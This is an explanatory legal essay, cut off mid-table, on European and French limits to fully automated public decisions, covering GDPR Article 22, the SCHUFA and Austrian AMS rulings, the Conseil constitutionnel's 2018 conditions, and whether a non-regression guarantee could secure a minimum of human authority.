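# Legal limits on fully automated public decisions, and whether they could become a guaranteed minimum of human authority

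## What is a fully automated public decision, and what would it mean to guarantee human authority?

A fully automated public decision is one that a public authority makes about a named person without a human playing any real part. Common examples are tax assessments, student grants, speeding fines and benefit payments. Lawyers usually call this a "solely automated" decision, a term close to the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation, which restricts such decisions. The Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French statutes against the constitution, also set out conditions for automated decisions in 2018. The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, requires people to oversee some of the systems that public bodies use.

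All three concern individual administrative decisions. The Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation to which most European states belong, defines these in its *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) as individual measures taken in the exercise of public authority that directly affect a person's rights, liberties or interests. The definition covers a letter refusing a benefit to one tenant, but not a law setting the rate of that benefit for everyone.

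### A housing-benefit office

Imagine an office that pays housing benefit. A tenant applies online. Her rent is €650 a month, and the tax register shows an income of €2,050 for the previous month. Under the (invented) statute, the benefit is 80% of the rent, counting rent only up to €600, minus 40% of any income above €800:

0.80 × 600 − 0.40 × (2,050 − 800) = 480 − 500 = −20

The result is below zero, so the office refuses. Software has fetched the income figure, done the calculation and sent the letter. The letter includes instructions for making an administrative appeal, which is a request that the office reconsider before any court does. She appeals and points out that €150 of her income was a one-off holiday payment, while the statute counts only "regular income". With €1,900 in the formula instead of €2,050, the deduction falls to €440 and the office owes her €40 a month.

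This part of the statute allows only one lawful outcome, so an official who sympathises with her cannot raise the €40 to €60. Now suppose the statute also has a hardship clause that allows the office to pay up to €200 a month, for up to six months, to a tenant who risks losing her home. Paying nothing, paying €100 until summer and paying the full amount may all be lawful in her case. The office then has discretion, which the Council of Europe defines as latitude to choose whichever of several legally admissible decisions it finds most appropriate. *Discretionary power (Administrative)*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, also includes the choice of whether to act at all in discretion.

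Under the 1980 recommendation, an authority exercising discretion must apply its general guidelines consistently and also take account of the particular circumstances of each case. Software that paid €100 to every tenant two months in arrears would meet only the first requirement.

The difference matters for automation because fixed rules are much easier to program. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, contrast law with an if/then structure, which programmers can turn into decision trees, with goal-oriented law, which only lists the interests that an official must weigh. But fixed rules can still need interpretation. "Regular income" gives the office no free choice, yet somebody has to work out what it means, and in the example a programmer did so by counting every payment in the register. In the Netherlands, the software for student finance applied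 one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court rejected.

The example has a real counterpart in Finland. Kela, the national benefits agency, publishes a list of the decisions it makes without human input, which it limits to matters that are "completely indisputable". Its software uses no rules derived from machine learning. Most entries are grants or routine adjustments, such as the award of child benefit, but the list also includes cancelling a housing allowance when the recipient has been granted a pension, and refusing social assistance when the applicant has sent no bank statements and nothing else prevents automated processing. That refusal is hard to classify, because missing documents look like a matter for a fixed rule, but a caseworker might have asked why they were missing. The share of automated decisions may soon grow from about 20% to about 80% under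 a planned information system, according to Quinn (2026) in *Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive*, a second-hand copy of Finnish news in easy language.

### Four places for a human

In the housing-benefit office, a person could stand at any of four places:

- writing the rules, which includes the statute, the office's guidelines and the software that turns both into calculations;
- deciding the case, by reading the tenant's file and reaching a result;
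- checking a proposed decision, after the software has produced a refusal and before the office sends it;
- reconsidering the decision on appeal, if the tenant objects.

Dutch student grants passed through all four, as Bovens and Zouridis describe. Until the 1960s officials decided each application and had wide discretion. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. After computers arrived in the mid-1960s, the ministry standardised the process step by step, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 statute confirmed the change. Clerks typed in forms, the computer produced and printed the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection.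 The system designers and legal staff who converted the statute into software now made the real choices.

The sewing and the car are reasons not to be nostalgic, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them. But the history also shows why the claim that "a human is involved" is ambiguous. It was true of Dutch student grants in 1960, 1982 and 1990, but in 1960 it meant that an official decided, whereas in 1990 it meant that people had written the program and that others would look at a complaint.

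Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers tend to look only for a person involved in one particular decision, although people also design the system, choose its data and act on its results. Whether such a person exists depends on how one describes the task. A lift has no human operator if the task is moving the cabin, but it has one if the task includes choosing the floor. An agency can likewise claim that humans are involved by defining "the decision" as the whole benefit scheme, even though there may be no human involved in refusing a particular tenant.

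Between 2015 and 2020, the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials gave applications more or less scrutiny depending on the level (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). When two organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it used the tool only to allocate applications, not to decide them. Officials did make the final decisions, but this reply left out how the sorting affected what they would look for. The Home Office gave up the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

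Whether a decision is fully automated can depend on its outcome. Under the rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel-authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, the system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks against databases and risk indicators find no match. If there is a match, staff in a member state examine the application and decide, so only a human can refuse it. If the housing-benefit office had used the same design, the tenant in the example would have met a caseworker before her refusal instead of after it.

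A person can be present at one of the four places without having any power there. Suppose the office hires a clerk to approve the software's refusals and gives her 300 a day. In a working day of seven and a half hours, she has 90 seconds for each. Her screen shows an income of €2,050 without a breakdown, so she cannot notice the holiday payment. This is nominal review, meaning human approval that in practice only confirms the machine's output. Meaningful human involvement requires a person with the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different result. Palmiotto reports a similar test in the European guidelines on the GDPR, under which a person who simply accepts the output does not count.

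Other definitions are looser. *Automated decision-making*, from Finland's Legal Register Centre, describes an automated decision as one made without review and approval by a human. Taken literally, that definition would exclude a refusal the clerk spent 90 seconds on, while under the European guidelines it would probably remain solely automated. The Finnish agency also automates matters in which a human has already assessed whatever calls for judgment. For instance, a caseworker might find that the tenant faces hardship and set the supplement, then leave the calculation and the letter to software. A human has then decided the part that matters, and nobody needs to approve the letter.

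A right to appeal to a human can also fail to guarantee human authority. When the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law in 1990, a driver could still appeal to the public prosecutor, who was then the first person to look at the case. Before the change, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but Bovens and Zouridis found that the new law no longer permitted this. The prosecutor who read the appeal therefore had no authority to act on what might be the driver's best argument.

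### What a non-regression guarantee would add

A non-regression guarantee is a rule that forbids lowering a level of legal protection already reached, either absolutely or unless stated conditions are met. It limits change over time, whereas everything so far concerns the position of humans at a given moment. It is attractive here partly because of the worry that people may lose influence over public decisions gradually, through steps that each look harmless.

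The idea is best known from environmental law. InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties, uses a strict definition drawn from the French jurist Michel Prieur, under which the principle prohibits any retreat from existing levels of protection and makes the protective rules non-revocable. Applied to public administration, it would protect a human-authority floor, the minimum power to decide people's cases that the law reserves for humans. For example, if tenants today have a right to a human decision on appeal, no later law could take that right away.

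A non-regression guarantee preserves the human authority that remains when it takes effect, so it may leave a great deal of automation in place. If software already issues all first refusals by then, the guarantee does not bring the caseworkers back; it only keeps the decisions people still make, such as those on appeal. This differs from a ban on automation, which settles who may decide now and which parliament can repeal next year.

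A guarantee of human authority is also different from a right to an explanation. According to Palmiotto, the AI Act gives people affected by decisions that rest on certain AI systems the right to ask the authority what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An explanation would help the tenant find the €150 mistake, but it would not give anyone in the office the power to correct it.

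Softer rules are harder to compare because many of them go by the same name. Belgium has a "standstill" principle under Article 23 of its constitution, which covers social and environmental rights. PwC Legal's *No U-turn on LEZ* summarises it as a ban on substantially reducing protection without adequate justification, and reports that the Constitutional Court relied on it to suspend the postponement of Brussels' low-emission zone. VIVAT International's *Protecting Human Dignity* (2026), a campaign group's account and so hardly neutral, describes a Belgian ruling that found a significant and unjustified reduction in social assistance and decent housing. Hungarian doctrine is stricter, at least as written. According to Sulyok (2023), the legislature may weaken environmental protection only if this is strictly necessary to enforce a competing human right or a constitutional objective, and proportionate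 to that aim.

Suppose parliament wants to abolish human appeals for housing-benefit disputes worth less than €50 a month, so that the office can process all claims faster. Our tenant, whose dispute is over €40, would lose her right to a human appeal. The three rules could well treat this reform differently. The strict rule forbids it. Under the Hungarian test, the government would have to show that no milder measure would achieve its aim, and speed alone might not qualify as an aim. Under the Belgian test, a court would first ask whether the loss is substantial, and the government could argue that €40 is not.

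All of these rules need a reference level, the state of protection against which a court judges a later change. Mitchell and Munro, in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, find that treaty clauses on non-regression may leave open how to identify and measure a regression. That would be at least as difficult here. If the office keeps its appeal officers but cuts their time per file from forty minutes to four, no legal text has changed, and whether protection has fallen depends on whether the reference level includes time.

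### Who can change which law

The strength of a guarantee depends as much on the legal rank of the rule that contains it as on the rule's wording. Prieur's *Non-regression in environmental law* contrasts the idea of non-regression with the maxim that "what a law can do can be undone by another law". The maxim is basically correct for ordinary statutes, because a later parliament can repeal a statute even if an earlier one promised never to do so.

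| Source of law | Who can change it | What a change normally takes |
|---|---|---|
| National statute | The national parliament | A simple majority |
| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, on a proposal from the European Commission | A majority in the Parliament, and in the Council 55% of the states with 65% of the EU's population |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | The member states together | Agreement and ratification by all 27 |
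| National constitution | Differs by country | In Germany, two-thirds of both chambers; in Belgium, an election and then a two-thirds majority |

Statutes can change quickly. Kela (2025) reported that the Finnish government proposed amendments to the agency's governing law in September 2025 and that Parliament approved them about two months later, on 18 November. One amendment made it possible to remove officials' names from benefit decisions to protect them from threats and harassment. The change was small, since customers can still find out who decided and officials kept all their powers, but it made the human behind a decision less visible.

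The GDPR and the AI Act are EU regulations, so they apply directly in every member state and prevail over conflicting national statutes. No national parliament can repeal them, though a regulation can leave some choices to national law. The Charter has the same rank as the EU's founding treaties. It always binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law.

National constitutions stand above national statutes, and the French conditions of 2018 draw their force from the French constitution. The EU's Court of Justice holds that EU law prevails over national constitutions too, but this is disputed. *Belgian Constitutional Court Adopts National Identity Discourse*, a commentary on a 2016 judgment, describes how the Belgian court set some limits to that primacy, apparently following Germany's constitutional court.

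Do European law's current limits on solely automated public decisions secure a minimum of human authority that a legislature cannot simply remove? Could lawmakers turn those limits into an explicit guarantee that human decision rights in public administration may not be reduced, and word it precisely enough to settle hard cases?

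## What does Article 22 of the GDPR forbid, and what does it leave to governments?

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. France adopted an earlier version of this rule in 1978, and the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive contained another. The present wording dates from 2016, and the European Commission proposed to amend it in November 2025.

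Lawyers disagreed for years about whether people have to claim the "right" in Article 22(1). If they did, the housing-benefit office could automate every refusal and stop only for tenants who objected. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, reported that most of the legal literature instead read the paragraph as a general ban. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. It held that Article 22(1) lays down a "prohibition in principle" that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so an office that automates its refusals without a permitted ground breaks the law from the first refusal.

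### Three conditions

The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. It protects only natural persons, because the GDPR does not cover data about companies, so Article 22 does not stop a tax office from assessing a limited company entirely by machine.

Decisions in public administration usually have effects serious enough for Article 22 to apply. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018 give the grant or denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. As worded, the article covers favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, so an automatic award of child benefit also needs a permitted ground.

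It is unclear whether Article 22 covers simple formulas. Recital 71, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of the GDPR, refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, such as their work performance or reliability, and multiplying a rent by 0.80 does not seem to do that. But the article itself covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that it covers other kinds too, and Lazcoz and de Hert read it this way. If they are right, the prohibition covers the housing-benefit formula as well as a statistical model that predicts who will commit fraud.

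The hardest word in Article 22 is "solely". Taken literally, it would let an office avoid the ban by hiring a clerk to approve 300 refusals a day. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the word had long been a concern. European guidelines already said that such nominal review doesn't count as human involvement, but guidelines do not bind courts. In SCHUFA, the court instead asked whether the decision might have been made before a human became involved.

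### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA sells scores to banks and other firms. Each score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, based on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it did not decide anything, since its customers made the contracts.

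Hesse's data-protection authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide about a contract with the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the judges found the term broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. On the score's effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

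The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, splitting the work between two firms would defeat the article's purpose. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have to give her one but could not, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

After SCHUFA, an official's signature on the letter is no longer enough to take a decision outside Article 22. It also matters how much the official relied on output produced without human involvement. The British Home Office defended its visa tool by saying that officials took the final decisions. SCHUFA would have weakened that defence, but the claimants would still have had to show that the officials drew strongly on the tool's risk levels.

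The judgment does not specify how strongly an official must rely on the software's output. Suppose the clerk in the housing-benefit office confirms 297 of the 300 refusals she reviews. If the software is right 99% of the time, a careful official with plenty of time for each file would also confirm about 297, so the rate alone proves little about how much the clerk relies on the software. A court would have to look at the files in which the software was wrong and find out whether she noticed.

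It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies when a single authority both produces and uses a score. The judges were worried about circumvention in a situation with three parties, whereas a benefits office that runs its own scoring tool has both the score and the file, so it could explain the result. But the judges also relied on the score's "determining role" in the outcome, and a score produced by the office itself can play the same role.

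### Contract, consent and law

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and also lays down "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests;
- the person has explicitly consented.

If an organisation relies on contract or consent to automate a decision, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person at least obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. An applicant for an online loan can therefore insist that someone at the bank look at her case.

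Public authorities can seldom rely on contract or consent. The tenant has no contract with the housing-benefit office, only a claim under a statute. Her consent would also be doubtful, because she needs the money for rent and cannot easily refuse. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and under recital 43 it should not be relied on where there is a clear imbalance, particularly with a public authority.

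The remaining exception, Article 22(2)(b), lets a parliament authorise by law the decisions that Article 22(1) prohibits. The right to human intervention in Article 22(3) does not apply to this exception. The law must include "suitable measures" to protect people's rights, but as Lazcoz and de Hert pointed out, Article 22 does not specify which measures are suitable, and member states made different choices. The text of Article 22 gave a lender's customer a clearer right to human intervention than a citizen dealing with the state.

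Recital 71 goes further than the article. It recommends safeguards "in any case", whichever ground applies, including human intervention, specific information, an opportunity to comment, an explanation of the decision and a way to challenge it. It also refers to laws that "expressly" authorise automated decisions, including for monitoring fraud and tax evasion, and says such measures should not concern a child. But recitals only help to interpret the articles and do not create duties of their own.

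In SCHUFA the CJEU used the recital to fill the gap. A law under Article 22(2)(b) must at least provide for human intervention by the controller (the body responsible for the processing), the chance to comment and the right to challenge the decision. It must also require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The CJEU gave this as guidance to the Wiesbaden court, outside its formal answer, so a government could try to argue that it was not essential to the ruling, but it would be risky to base a benefits system on that argument.

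Here is how three versions of a housing-benefit statute might fare:

- *"The office may decide applications by automated means."* This fails, as it contains no safeguards at all.
- *"The office may decide applications by automated means. Applicants may appeal to the administrative court."* This probably fails too. A judge is human, but the intervention has to come from the controller, which is the office.
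- *"The office may decide applications by automated means. On request, an official shall hear the applicant and reconsider the decision."* This provides the human part. The statute would still need rules on errors, data security and discrimination.

Under the last version, software could issue every first decision, including every refusal. No official would need to open the tenant's file unless she asked. Lazcoz and de Hert therefore describe the human in these cases as "out of the loop" and available on request. Of the four points at which a person could be involved, the EU rule guarantees only reconsideration after the decision. A tenant who does not understand the letter, or has given up, may never ask for it.

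### Other limits on the authorising law

According to the CJEU, a law authorising automated decisions must also comply with Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires accurate data among other things, and Article 6, which lists the lawful grounds for processing. Where a private firm relies on its legitimate interests, for instance, national law cannot decide in advance how those interests weigh against the rights of the person concerned. Public bodies normally rely on a legal duty or a public task, and for those grounds Article 6(3) expressly lets member states lay down the rules. Parliaments therefore have more room to regulate public bodies than credit agencies.

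National constitutional courts can ask for more protection. *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes a Slovak Constitutional Court ruling on automated assessments by state agencies. The court held that the law should contain additional protection, and suggested checks of the system's error rate, reliable and non-discriminatory criteria, and notice to the people affected. These measures might well prevent more wrong refusals than a tired reviewer would, but they do not give any official the power to decide a case.

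Under Article 22(4), an automated decision may use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. If the office wanted software to award the hardship supplement to tenants with serious illnesses, it would need such a law. A parliament can therefore also authorise automated decisions that use sensitive data, provided the law is proportionate and respects the essence of the right to data protection.

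Article 23 permits restrictions on the rights in Articles 12 to 22, including Article 22 itself, but only through a legislative measure that serves one of the listed aims. These range from national security to "important objectives of general public interest", which explicitly include taxation, public health and social security, fields in which authorities make millions of decisions. A restriction must also respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The law must define, where relevant, the restriction's scope and the safeguards against abuse.

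A parliament can authorise fully automated decisions under Article 22(2)(b), but it would need Article 23 to remove the safeguards. Withholding details of a fraud model during an investigation seems defensible, since suspects could use them to avoid detection. It would be much harder to argue that abolishing human review of a €40 dispute is necessary because officials are expensive. Article 23 does not state whether human review is part of the "essence" of fundamental rights, which every restriction must respect.

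### The separate rule for police

The GDPR does not apply when police and prosecutors process data to prevent or prosecute crime. Directive 2016/680 covers this processing, and because it is a directive, member states have to write its rules into national law. Its Article 11 requires them to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides appropriate safeguards. Article 11 has no exception for consent or contract. It also bans profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

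Article 11 itself states the minimum safeguard, "at least the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller". This makes the police rule clearer than Article 22(2)(b), where the same minimum depends on a recital and a judgment. But the police rule is also narrower, because a purely favourable legal effect does not trigger it.

Lazcoz and de Hert mention a third provision of this type, in the 2016 directive on airline passenger data. It forbids authorities to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person, or otherwise significantly affects them, only because of the automated processing of those data. Unlike Article 22 and the police rule, it has no clause that lets national law authorise exceptions, so the EU legislature can evidently set limits that national parliaments cannot lift.

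### What the authority must explain

The CJEU's press release on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), concerns the information that people can demand about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her creditworthiness automatically. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15 of the GDPR requires. When she tried to enforce that judgment, another court asked the CJEU what the company had to hand over.

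In February 2025 the CJEU answered that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers. National law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

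In *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lawyer's summary, Helbing describes the purpose as letting people verify that the data are accurate and the processing lawful. So the housing-benefit office would have to tell the tenant which income it had counted, and it might add that she would have received €40 a month if her income had been €150 lower.

However, this duty depends on Article 22. Article 15 guarantees information about the logic of automated decisions "at least" where Article 22 covers them. If the office persuades a court that its clerk takes the decisions, the tenant may lose her claim to that explanation. She also loses the safeguards of an authorising law, including the right to ask for human intervention, because the court considers that a human has already decided her case. A nominal review that passes as a real one could therefore leave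 her worse off than open automation.

### Austria's employment service

Austrian courts had to consider how these rules apply to a public body in a case about the country's public employment service, the AMS. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), describes the system. From 2016 the AMS developed software called AMAS, which calculates how likely a jobseeker is to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The inputs include age group, sex, education, health impairments, caring duties, career history and the regional labour market. AMAS then places the person in a group with high, medium or low chances. It does not take account of motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

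A jobseeker's group affected what help they could get. PPC Land, an online marketing news site that quotes a later ruling in the case, reports that jobseekers in the low group could use 90–95% of support measures but not expensive specialised training. Under the AMS's internal guidelines, an adviser had to discuss the result with the jobseeker, decide on the person's chances and record any disagreement.

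In August 2020 the data-protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, when its use was to become compulsory, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that no statute allowed this kind of profiling and that the system also breached Article 22. Only internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, and the authority thought these guidelines did not bind the AMS and were not open to review. It also thought some advisers might simply adopt the score.

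The Federal Administrative Court, the lower court in the case, lifted the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and the guidelines reserved the decision for advisers. The authority had objected that consultations were getting shorter, so advisers might adopt the score routinely. The court replied that this concerned whether the AMS prevented misuse of the system, not whether the system was lawful, so it in effect judged the guidelines without considering how advisers used the score in practice.

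The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment and annulled this ruling two weeks later. It held, in the AMS's favour, that the employment statute described the service's tasks clearly enough to justify processing the data, even without mentioning profiling, and that helping people into work was a substantial public interest that justified using health data. The court's headnote to the judgment, *RS Vwgh 2023/12/21 Ro 2021/04/0010* (2024), also classes this activity of the AMS as action under private law, so a stricter Austrian rule for public authorities did not apply. That classification does not exempt the AMS from Article 22, which binds both public and private bodies.

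The court treated Article 22 as a separate question, and accounts of its answer differ. IOE's *Austria*, a news item from an employers' organisation, reports that the court classified the use of the algorithm as automated decision-making. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database, reports that the court ordered the case to be reassessed. Eurofound's version fits later events better, because the lower court examined the question again and decided in favour of the AMS.

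In that second ruling, of 1 September 2025, the lower court looked more closely at the advisers. PPC Land lists the safeguards it relied on:

- advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing her chances;
- they could, and sometimes had to, depart from the calculated value, and the software could not overwrite their correction;
- they received training, an explanation of each classification and a contact person who checked implausible results;
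- the AMS monitored how often advisers changed values, so that it could step in if someone always agreed with the machine.

The data-protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to follow algorithmic recommendations, but the court found no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite clear instructions not to.

This answer is much better than the one from 2020. The safeguards cover authority, information and competence, which are three of the four things that meaningful involvement requires. They are weaker on the fourth, time, because none of them guarantees an adviser a minimum number of minutes per person. The authority had originally complained about shorter consultations. The evidence was also limited, because the AMS had piloted the system since late 2018 but never made it compulsory. The monitoring could eventually show whether advisers depart from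 the score when they should. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though Eurofound notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

### Is the prohibition too easy to avoid?

Lazcoz and de Hert called Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right" in 2022. They wrote that its 1995 predecessor had been rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented. They also cited a comparison with Swiss cheese, because of the large holes. An organisation can stay outside the article by adding a human to the decision. Nothing in the GDPR entitles the person affected to find out who that human was or what they did, so she would have to challenge their involvement without knowing either.

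The SCHUFA judgment, a year later, answers part of this criticism, because a human signature at the end is no longer enough to take a decision outside Article 22. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner considered it more broadly relevant to AI systems that prepare decisions for others, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. Some authorities had already been strict. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Portuguese decision against a university that monitored exams with software, and concludes from it that giving a person the power to decide may not be enough without clear instructions or training on when to follow the system.

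The Austrian case suggests that governments can still avoid Article 22 by adding human involvement, but less easily. Adding a clerk is no longer enough on its own, whereas adding trained advisers, interviews and monitoring was. If the advisers really use their powers, the government is complying with the rule rather than evading it. A court that mainly sees instructions and training plans will struggle to tell whether they do, and the experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that instructions are enough.

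Even a strict reading of Article 22 would mainly constrain administrations that automate decisions without parliament's authorisation. If the AMS had lost in 2025, the Austrian parliament could still have authorised the system by ordinary statute, as long as the statute included the safeguards that SCHUFA requires, such as a right to see an official on request. Article 22 would not then have required the interviews that advisers held before any assessment.

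## What conditions did France's Conseil constitutionnel set in 2018?

In 2018, France used the exception in Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR to pass an ordinary statute letting public authorities decide individual cases by algorithm alone, in any field outside criminal justice, if they respected certain safeguards. A group of senators challenged the statute before it came into force. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the provision on automated decisions and explained what the safeguards require.

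The Conseil has nine appointed members. Sixty deputies or sixty senators can refer a statute to it after parliament adopts the statute and before the president signs it, and these decisions carry the letters DC. Since 2010, a party to a court case can also contest a statute already in force, and decisions in those cases are marked QPC.

Until 2018, France's 1978 data-protection law banned solely automated decisions in public administration. In *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), France's ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, quotes the government's reasons for lifting the ban. The government argued that protecting people's rights did not always seem to require human intervention, and gave the calculation of income tax as an example. It also mentioned the fight against fraud, a less obvious example because judging whether someone is dishonest takes more than calculation.

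### The senators' objections

Paragraphs 65 and 66 of the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) set out the new provision and the case against it. The senators argued that an authority deciding by algorithm alone would give up its power to assess each person's situation. They also objected to self-learning systems, which can change the rules or criteria they apply while in use.

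Suppose the housing-benefit office used such a system, and it began to refuse tenants who had moved twice in a year because earlier tenants like them had often had to repay money. The office might not know the rule existed, so it could not explain the basis for a refusal. The constitution gives the prime minister the power to make regulations, but software would have made this one. Nobody could have published the rule, since nobody could have determined it in advance. The senators raised all three points, and added that the provision was either empty or too complex to understand.

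### How the Conseil answered

In paragraphs 67 to 69, the Conseil dealt with the claim that the government was handing its rule-making power to machines. It held that the provision lets an authority assess a person's situation by algorithm only according to "rules and criteria defined in advance" by the controller. The provision does not allow decisions without a legal basis, or the use of any rules other than the law in force.

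This allows automation even where the law permits more than one outcome. The housing-benefit office could decide in advance that every tenant two months in arrears gets a supplement of €100, or €150 if she has children, and let software apply the scale. The Conseil therefore only partly answered the senators' point about individual assessment. Under paragraph 69, a person must have chosen the criteria, but nobody has to consider a tenant whose hardship the criteria don't cover.

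An example in the ombudsman's report shows how much those criteria can affect who is selected. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a university institute, helps select applicants with its own algorithm, which uses the gap between a pupil's marks and the class average and favours pupils with scholarships. In 2023, pupils from an outreach programme called *cordées de la réussite* made up 19% of its shortlist, compared with the 3% they would have made up with the ministry's standard tool.

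Paragraph 70 then lists three conditions for basing an individual decision on an algorithm alone:

- **Disclosure.** The decision must state explicitly that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must tell the person on request how the algorithm mainly works.
- **Appeal.** The person must be able to lodge an administrative appeal, and the authority may not rely exclusively on the algorithm when it decides that appeal.
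- **Data.** The algorithm may not process sensitive data, which include data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation, as well as genetic and biometric data.

The Conseil ruled that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm if disclosing how it works would harm certain protected secrets or interests, such as public security or the prevention of offences. The authority must give up either secrecy or full automation, and the rule does not allow the competing interests to be weighed. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice left a court or data-protection authority to weigh trade secrets against a person's right to an explanation.

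The appeal condition also goes further than the minimum in the SCHUFA judgment, which only requires human intervention on request. Our tenant could write to the office about her €150 holiday payment, and an official would have to consider something besides the software's result. But the word "exclusively" allows a nominal review, in which the official reruns the calculation, glances at the file and confirms the refusal. The tenant can then go to court, where the judge can require the office to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.

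The French statute is stricter on sensitive data than the GDPR, which lets a parliament authorise their use. In France, software alone could not award a hardship supplement on the basis of a tenant's illness. The scope of the rule is uncertain. According to the ombudsman, the EU's Court of Justice has tended to read "sensitive data" broadly, including data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, and many social-benefit files contain information about disability. The rule also does not fully protect against discrimination, because sex, place of residence and being a single parent are not sensitive data, and a learned model can use shopping habits as a substitute for sex.

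Under paragraph 71, the controller must master the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it applied the algorithm to her. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018), by the rapporteur in the lower house, had added the explanation requirement to make clear what mastery involved. The Conseil concluded that a decision may not rest solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's "control and validation".

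In paragraph 72 the Conseil held that parliament had provided appropriate safeguards, and it upheld the provision without a formal reservation. Most of the conditions therefore came from parliament. The Conseil derived from them the bans on secret algorithms and on uncontrolled self-learning ones. It did not have to decide whether fewer or weaker safeguards would have been enough, so the judgment establishes that these safeguards are sufficient but not that the constitution requires every one of them. A later parliament could rely on this to justify dropping one.

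### The conditions in today's statutes

The conditions are now in Article 47 of the 1978 data-protection law, as amended, and in the code on relations between the public and the administration. Lanna (2026), in *France*, points out that no French statute defines an automated administrative decision. France also has no general legal basis for public bodies' use of algorithms, only a set of provisions that together outline one.

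The code's duties are broader than Article 47. They apply whenever an algorithm contributes to an individual decision, even if an official takes it, and they protect companies as well as people. The ombudsman's report describes four of them, all subject to exceptions for protected secrets:

| Duty of the authority | Scope | If the authority ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| State on the decision that it rests on an algorithm (Article L. 311-3-1) | Decisions based wholly or partly on an algorithm | A solely automated decision is void; for others the law provides no penalty |
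| Explain on request the algorithm's role, the data and their sources, the parameters and weights applied, and the operations performed | The same decisions | No penalty |
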